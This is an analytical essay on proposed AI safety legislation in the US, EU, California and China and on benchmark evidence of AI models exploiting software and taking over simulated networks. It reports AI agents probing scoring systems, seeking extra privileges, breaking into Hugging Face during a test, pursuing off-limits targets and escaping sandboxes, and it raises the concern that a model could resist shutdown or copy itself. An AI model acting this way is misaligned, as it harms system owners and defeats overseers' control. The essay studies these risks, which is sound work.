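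Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the practical objection that a capable model may resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. That is a reason to doubt that a switch will always work, but also to make companies build one before they need it. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu points out that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down a model they have lost control of.

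### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. It would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, covering danger thresholds, the security of model weights, and decisions about releasing a model or using it internally (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Companies already set such thresholds for themselves, but under the bill their plans would have to meet federal minimum requirements, and an independent auditor would check every year whether each company had followed its plan.

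According to BillTrack50, licensed outside organisations would continuously assess the very largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would therefore license the examiners rather than the models. A developer would have to publish a report before releasing a model but, unlike a drug company, would not need a permit. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated models, which is closer to a permit system. In September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on a newer AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

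Anthropic has also asked for binding rules. In June it called on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones (Quartz, 2026). But the confidential draft bill it then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would make it difficult to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

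Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits. However, Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

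The June export controls gave Anthropic a reason to want a court involved. But during a long hearing, people could keep using a dangerous model, or downloading it if its weights were public. An order that took effect immediately and lapsed unless a court confirmed it within a fixed time would address both concerns. Orders under the Kill Switch Act would take effect immediately, but the act sets no deadline for the appeals court.

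Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to revise the wording that would override state laws.

The table compares these proposals with the rules already in force in California and the European Union.

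| Rule | Testing before release | Power to stop a model | Incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers assess risks under their own published plans | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers assess risks, usually with outside evaluators | European Commission | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | In force, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
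| FRONTIER Act | Report before release; licensed organisations assess the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Required | In a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | Within 15 days | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who can certify themselves | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Under revision in October |

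### Rules already in force

California's SB 53 comes closest to what companies already do voluntarily. It requires a large developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. The statute's definition of such a risk, in the text published by CounselStack, has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion that Anthropic later used. It covers a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but less clearly covers one that a criminal directs step by step. The state can fine a company that breaks its plan, but can't block a model's release.

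The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they meet those duties by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It lists cyber offence among four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The definition of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for unskilled people and automating the work of finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

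Signatories must report their assessment to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, but they don't have to wait for its approval. The European Commission can test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the broadest binding regime described here, but its strongest powers are only a few months old.

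China regulates both AI services and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures mainly concern content and don't apply to models offered only outside China. A separate 2021 regulation requires makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It also forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

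### Open-weight models

Because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, any control over open weights has to come before release. The EU's AI Act partly reflects this. It exempts most open models from some of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that offer a model as a service, so a developer that published its weights and hosted nothing would not be covered unless Homeland Security changed the definition.

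American lawmakers have paid more attention to who uses Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. They want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. They warn that companies that come to depend on the Chinese models would need years to remove them.

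These measures could protect the government from hidden faults in foreign software, but they would do little to stop AI attacks. Rules for federal contractors don't bind criminals, who can download the same models from anywhere. If the new American models were as capable and as easy to alter, attackers could use those too. A rule aimed at attacks would have to require testing of every sufficiently capable open model before release, wherever its developer was based, and American law can't force a Chinese company to comply.

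### Slowness and evasion

Congress is the best evidence for the objection that legislation is too slow. In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Eleven AI bills had left House committees over the summer without reaching the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills on kill switches were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when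 a new Congress begins in January.

Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, offered an alternative in testimony to a House subcommittee. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) recommends strengthening the channels through which developers already share information with the government and one another, because this would be faster than building new institutions. That is probably right for sharing warnings. But the Forum has six members, all American, and a voluntary channel reaches only the companies that join it.

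Supporters of regulation reply that Congress can pass a general law once and leave the details to officials, who can change them faster. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for ruling this out. The FRONTIER Act allows it only in part. According to its official summary, an official could raise the thresholds of computing, revenue and spending that bring a company under the law, which would exempt more companies. The summary mentions no power to lower them, which officials would need if a small company learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

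A country can apply its rules to any company that sells there, as the EU does, so moving abroad achieves little for a developer that wants to keep its customers there. Attackers could still switch to foreign models, and open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them for free. But as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, rules for the leading developers can delay attackers' access to the most dangerous abilities.

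### Companies' influence on the rules

According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, the day after a White House order on AI security and in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders. Anthropic has also supplied a draft, so Congress has proposals from two of the companies it wants to regulate. The American bills exempt small developers, which gives little support to the usual fear among critics of regulation that large companies will use such influence to burden smaller rivals. The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold alone would exclude almost every start-up.

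Large companies might gain more from rules that are too weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary approaches, finds that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A federal law could then override the state laws that did pass. LawAI researcher Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), calls the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws. The organisations that signed ARI's letter want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, but a weak federal law could not cancel stronger state laws.

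### Governments that attack

Governments also use software flaws to spy and to sabotage, which gives them a reason to keep some unfixed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft after losing control of the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An earlier warning from the NSA could have given defenders years longer to install a patch.

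China's 2021 regulation creates a similar temptation, because the state learns of software flaws before most users can fix them. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) suggested that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by hackers based in China. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it restricts companies more than the governments that wrote it.

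Compulsory testing could make this conflict worse. An agency that measures how well a model finds flaws in a common operating system may learn of new ones that its own hackers would want to know about. The obvious safeguard is to give testing to a body that does no hacking and require it to report every flaw to the software's maker. The Kill Switch Act partly follows this principle by relying on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, though it also requires consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Keeping testing separate from hacking is harder when a government wants its testers to have secret knowledge, because the agencies that carry out attacks hold most of it.

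Since 2010 the United States has had an internal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that agencies disclosed 39 in 2023, but it did not publish how many they kept.

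## Can AI models write working exploits?

In 2024 Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 exploited most of 15 known vulnerabilities when the researchers gave it descriptions of them. The leading models of late 2026 can also write exploits for web browsers and operating systems, and sometimes find the flaws themselves. Their success rate depends heavily on how much the tester tells them and which protections the target has.

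### How far models get with a browser flaw

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 is a difficult target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short description and the patch, but no proof of concept. It had three attempts of 300 turns each, with one round of reasoning and one tool use per turn. V8's normal protections stayed on.

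The test checks 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. In the first tier, a model reaches the flawed code, and in the second it makes that code misbehave. The third tier requires control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a fault in the engine from spreading to the rest of the program. The fourth requires control beyond the sandbox. In the top tier, the model takes over the program and then runs code of its choosing.

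All nine models reached the flawed code in at least 38 of the 41 cases. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws and gained control inside the sandbox with 13, but got beyond it with only two. Mythos Preview triggered 37, got beyond the sandbox with 21 and ran its own code with 18. No other model ran its own code in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did so once with OpenAI's own scaffold. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran its own code with 21 flaws, not 18, because they include a second set of runs in which the scaffold prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview was the most expensive model, at an average of $204 per attempt compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

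In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert who had written an earlier exploit. They had rejected the plan as too complex to work reliably.

Because the other models' failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, Lee and Brumley concluded that those models lacked the reasoning for the later tiers. But a model can also stop early when it could still make progress. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) kept two open-weight models working for up to 2,000 turns, past the points where they would otherwise have stopped. One of them, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, raised its score from 32.4 to 53.3 percent on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited. An improved scaffold brought that to 67.0 percent, above the 58.6 percent that GPT-5.5 scored on the same flaws in 300 turns.

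These percentages include partial progress. Each is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model showed on each flaw, and running its own code counts as all 16. A model can therefore score 67 percent without fully exploiting two-thirds of the flaws. The gains shrank as the runs went on and were smaller on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had not exploited. Even so, a test that ends when the model gives up underestimates what a patient attacker could get from it.

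### Why ExploitGym has two totals

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covered far more software. It contains 898 patched vulnerabilities, 520 of them in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent received the source code, a description of the vulnerability and a proof of concept, but not the patch. It had one two-hour attempt to capture a flag that it could reach only by running code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. Academics designed the test with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

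| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Same tasks with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent used the flaw specified in the task. Agents often noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one, and switched to it. Less often, an agent concluded that the intended flaw was impossible to exploit and searched the program for another. Mythos Preview's 69 extra flags are therefore some evidence that it can find vulnerabilities without directions, although a model may already have information about flaws in old versions of a program.

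An AI judge determined which flaw an agent had used. When human experts checked 58 runs, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their verdicts in all 58 and one based on Claude matched them in 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed Anthropic's runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues say that all the models had identical prompts.

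The protections make a much bigger difference. The main test switched off standard defences such as memory randomisation. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Opus 4.6 lost all of its successes and Mythos Preview lost 71 percent, which left it with 45, or about 5 percent of the 898 tasks. Ordinary defences, most of them many years old, still stop most exploits by these models. But the number that got past them rose from none to 45 in the few months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

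With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 18 of 41 in ExploitBench. ExploitBench gave models three attempts and let them read the patch. It also drew its flaws from a list of V8 exploits, whereas many of ExploitGym's came from fuzzers, and some of those may not be exploitable. Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws are exploitable, so the highest possible score is unknown.

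The two-hour limit also reduced the number of tasks Mythos Preview solved. In a longer trial, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours, and its progress had not levelled off when the trial ended after six hours.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Both tests use flaws people have already found. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days in early 2026, partly because a model can't have read about a flaw nobody has published. The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The model also wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws, and another exploit that let an outsider take full control of a FreeBSD file server without a password.

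Anthropic compared its new model, Mythos Preview, with the model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway to another 29. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

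Many of the flaws Mythos Preview found did not lead to exploits, so Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities does not imply that it has thousands of exploits. The OpenBSD flaw did not give an attacker control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues thought the 16-year-old flaw in the video library would be hard to exploit. The model also found a serious flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

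Outside evidence is stronger for the model's discoveries than for its exploits. When a software maker patches a reported flaw, as the makers of OpenBSD and the video library did, the flaw was almost certainly real. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. The rise is consistent with Anthropic's account, though heavier searching may explain part of it. But a patch doesn't show whether the model could have exploited the flaw. ExploitBench provided the best outside evidence on this a month after the announcement.

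Anthropic's SCONE-bench requires a model to find a flaw as well as exploit it. The targets are smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose exploits became public in 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. Given eight tries at each contract in a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a total of $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. One of the contracts was exploited only by Mythos Preview. The dollar total is a rough measure of skill, since one rich contract can be worth more than several poor ones.

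### The test of GPT-6 Astra on real systems

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular, September 2026) reports the widest published test of exploitation without directions. Irregular, which tests models for their developers, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main set of tasks, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. The model gets a goal that the testers can verify, and nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route in advance. Some tasks require a zero-day, and others can be solved with a known vulnerability.

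GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved a task at the top level, Elite. Irregular had predicted the difficulty of each task, but the predictions fit the results poorly, since Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones and Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. The overall difference between the models is therefore easier to interpret than the difference at any one level.

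Astra found several zero-days during the test. One was in a widely used open-source database, where Astra's exploit let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. The testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for fixing them and has withheld the details, so outsiders can't yet check these findings.

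The company also tested Astra on two other sets of tasks. In ten simulated multistage operations, Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completed nine of the ten at least once. It solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. It succeeded in every attempt at the challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 85 percent of its attempts.

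Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was unable to successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's expert-led tests, in which Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. OpenAI's experts may have given the model more direction, and the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Both companies report that Astra can exploit well-protected software at least some of the time.

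### The newest scores

Older tests no longer distinguish between the leading models. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the best score rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle it was given.

*CyberGym* (2025) is larger, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects, but it requires only a proof of concept. In 2025, the best agent reproduced about 20 percent of the vulnerabilities. In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported scores between 81.8 and 85.6 percent for three models. Epoch AI thinks such closely grouped high scores hid how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

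The table gives the newest scores next to earlier ones. Those for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Task | Earlier score | Newest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | 10 percent, early 2024 | 100 percent, Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| CyberGym | Write a proof of concept for a known flaw | About 20 percent, 2025 | 85.6 percent, GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 |
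| ExploitBench | Exploit a known V8 flaw, with partial credit | 78.5 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 percent, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw in one of three kinds of software | 17.5 percent, Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 42.4 percent, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's newer V8 test | Exploit a V8 flaw from June to August 2026 | 5.5 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.0 percent, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

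A model reached the maximum score on ExploitBench less than four months after its release, although its designers built it to be hard. Scores on ExploitGym are still below the maximum. The two in the table are not directly comparable, because Mythos Preview had two hours for each task and OpenAI set no time limit. Under OpenAI's conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3 percent, about the same as the 30.4 percent OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

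Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 22.0 percent. Anthropic says Opus 5 is better than earlier models at identifying vulnerabilities but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so progress in one ability doesn't guarantee progress in the other. In November 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another improvement in finding flaws.

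### What can distort a score

A model may remember a solution from its training data. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, and people have written about how to exploit some of them. OpenAI therefore built the newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed shortly before Astra's release. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39.0 percent, but memory may not explain the whole drop. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Since 39 percent of 20 flaws is 7.8, the score must be an average over repeated attempts, whereas ExploitBench normally credits the best results from three attempts.

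GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 78.5 to 5.5 percent is less severe than it looks, partly because the newer test gives no credit for partial progress. OpenAI also says a limit on turns lowered Sol's score, which was 11.5 percent with fewer limits. Astra's result is still strong evidence of skill, especially since the model discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

Lee and Brumley saw models draw on general techniques from their training, as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorised exploits. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports clear cases of memorisation in a related test. The company threw out 63 of the model's solutions to programming tasks because the model had recalled the real fix. An attacker wouldn't care whether an exploit came from memory, but a model can remember only what somebody has already published.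 A score that rests on memory is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do with a new patch.

Agents also look for ways around the task. An audit of 615 runs of ExploitBench found 21 serious incidents, mostly agents examining the scoring system or trying to gain extra privileges. The test's defences blocked the attempts, and none earned credit. In a much worse case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking another test, ExploitGym. OpenAI later surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets that were off limits. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56 percent of runs according to one OpenAI document and 48 percent according to another. Astra did not go after them in any run.

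Some tests also distort the results by telling the model where the flaw is. ExploitBench supplies the patch, and ExploitGym supplies a proof of concept. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog "I've done some things", describes nine flaws that Mythos Preview had discovered. Several other models could identify all nine when the programmer pointed them to the right code and told them what to look for. The sceptics who reproduced Anthropic's findings with smaller models mostly gave similar help. Scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym are therefore a guide to the danger in the weeks when a patch has been published but the engineering firm's administrator has not yet installed it. FrontierCyber and SCONE-bench are better guides to zero-day attacks.

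### What models still fail to do

Even GPT-6 Astra fails more often than it succeeds on recent or unfamiliar targets. It left most of Irregular's medium and hard tasks unsolved and solved none of the Elite ones. Linux kernel flaws were particularly difficult for earlier models. Of the 193 in ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 and Mythos Preview exploited 12. With protections turned on, GPT-5.5 exploited 8 and Mythos Preview exploited 3.

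Models also misjudge what is possible. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped, which helps explain why Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6. Kang and colleagues found that when the scaffold made two models continue after declaring one of the 16 capabilities impossible, one model achieved that capability in 10.6 percent of cases and the other in 13.7 percent.

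Astra improved sharply at exploitation but barely at evasion, which means getting past a defender's detection tools. In Irregular's evasion tests, it succeeded in 52 percent of attempts, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests of known flaws also leave out much of what a real attack requires. ExploitGym does not include Windows, iOS or Android. ExploitBench runs every exploit against one exact version of V8. Lee and Brumley say they did not measure whether an exploit would work when the target's version is uncertain, or whether it could carry a harmful program past security software. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of its three attempts at the flaws it could fully exploit. A criminal attacking the engineering firm's file server might not know which version it was running, and a failed attempt could crash the server.

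## Can AI models take over a network on their own?

The strongest models of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network without human help, even one whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Nobody was watching for intruders in these tests, and there is much less evidence on how the models would do against a security team that notices them and responds.

An exploit for the engineering firm's file server would be only one part of such an attack. The agent would also have to work for hours without losing track of its task. AISI measures this ability on cyber ranges of increasing difficulty.

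### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. The designers planted a 32-step route through it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test covers only what happens after the first break-in. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of this range and an industrial one, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, which reports AISI's later tests, gives about 20 hours.

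The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same limit of 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The gain therefore came from the models rather than from using more tokens.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the study equates to about 6 of the expert's 14 hours. On average, an expert would need about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten, so counting steps can make an unfinished attack look closer to success than it was.

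In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to Blockport. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two versions of Mythos Preview more than a third of the time, even if they were equally good.

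Even if the gap is real, the later version need not be much better at any one step. By the formula for long chains, pⁿ, raising the success rate at each step from about 96.3 percent to about 98.4 percent doubles an agent's chance of completing a 32-step attack, from 30 percent to 60 percent.

### What a larger budget buys

AISI also varied the number of tokens and found that the average number of completed steps rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget:

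s(T) = a + b log₁₀ T

Here *s* is the average number of steps, *T* is the number of tokens, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in the token budget adds about *b* steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent can get this gain by paying for more tokens, without any particular skill.

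If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59 percent, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, which fits the 16 that Blockport reports. On that assumption, *b* is about 5.8, and each doubling of the budget adds fewer than two steps. Opus 4.6 would then need about 1.3 billion tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged in April. AISI has estimated that this model costs $85 per 100 million tokens, so an attempt would cost about $1,100.

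An attacker might make up for having an older model by spending about thirteen times as much. But nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and it would stop at any step the older model can't perform. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which gain the most from large token budgets.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. In the study of seven models, the most recent ones were the first to complete any steps reliably. They averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

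The later version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. This is better evidence of progress than its extra successes on The Last Ones. Completing all seven steps in three of ten attempts implies a success rate of about 84 percent per step, compared with 98.4 percent for the same model on The Last Ones. Cooling Tower's steps are much harder, so the length of an attack is a poor guide to its difficulty.

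Both networks were small and undefended. To learn whether models could break into a better-protected company, AISI needed a different kind of range.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on December 1, 2026. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design.

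The designers worked out how an intruder might attack the company and chose defences to match. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separately managed parts, for the office, network management and research. Administrators had a dedicated computer for sensitive work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and software on individual machines detected and blocked harmful programs. The agent's goal was to gain administrator control over the Windows computers in the research part. It received no other guidance, had no login credentials, and could not use the internet.

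The most important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, so nobody could be sure in advance that it had a solution. To succeed, an agent had to find a weakness that the designers and their expert reviewers had missed or had thought too hard to exploit.

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
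| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on its earlier ranges. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

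Twelve successes in a row show that the model normally succeeds, whereas Mythos Preview had finished an easier range in only some of its attempts. The model may still fail sometimes, since one with a 78 percent success rate would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding all twelve times. OpenAI released the two Astra models less than eleven weeks apart, and in that time the median cost of a successful attack fell by about 60 percent.

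The technical report, as Zorz quotes it, describes agents that formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its ranges before. Recall of a known attack would not easily explain it, because the network was new and its owners had published no solution. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical.

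AISI had not expected the range to be solved until 2027, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Sky News, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute spent five months building the network. Some coverage contrasted this with the five hours the model took to solve it, but the build time doesn't show how long a human intruder would need.

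### Conditions that helped or hindered the models

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. This is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but it means an ordinary customer could not expect the same help.

A configuration mistake also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that the models can gain privileges and move through a well-secured network, but weak evidence that they can enter one from outside.

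The mistake matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where the agent also began with access. It also matters less if the attacker has another way in. Someone who has bought an employee's password or found an unpatched machine on the edge of the network could give that access to an agent and let it carry out the rest of the attack. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test one starting point outside the network and one inside it.

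Zorz lists further conditions that made the attack easier. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because it did not work well on simulated machines. A company with every update installed and that protection on would have been a harder target. But many real companies do neither, and the engineering firm, which patches slowly, has fewer defences than the fictional company had.

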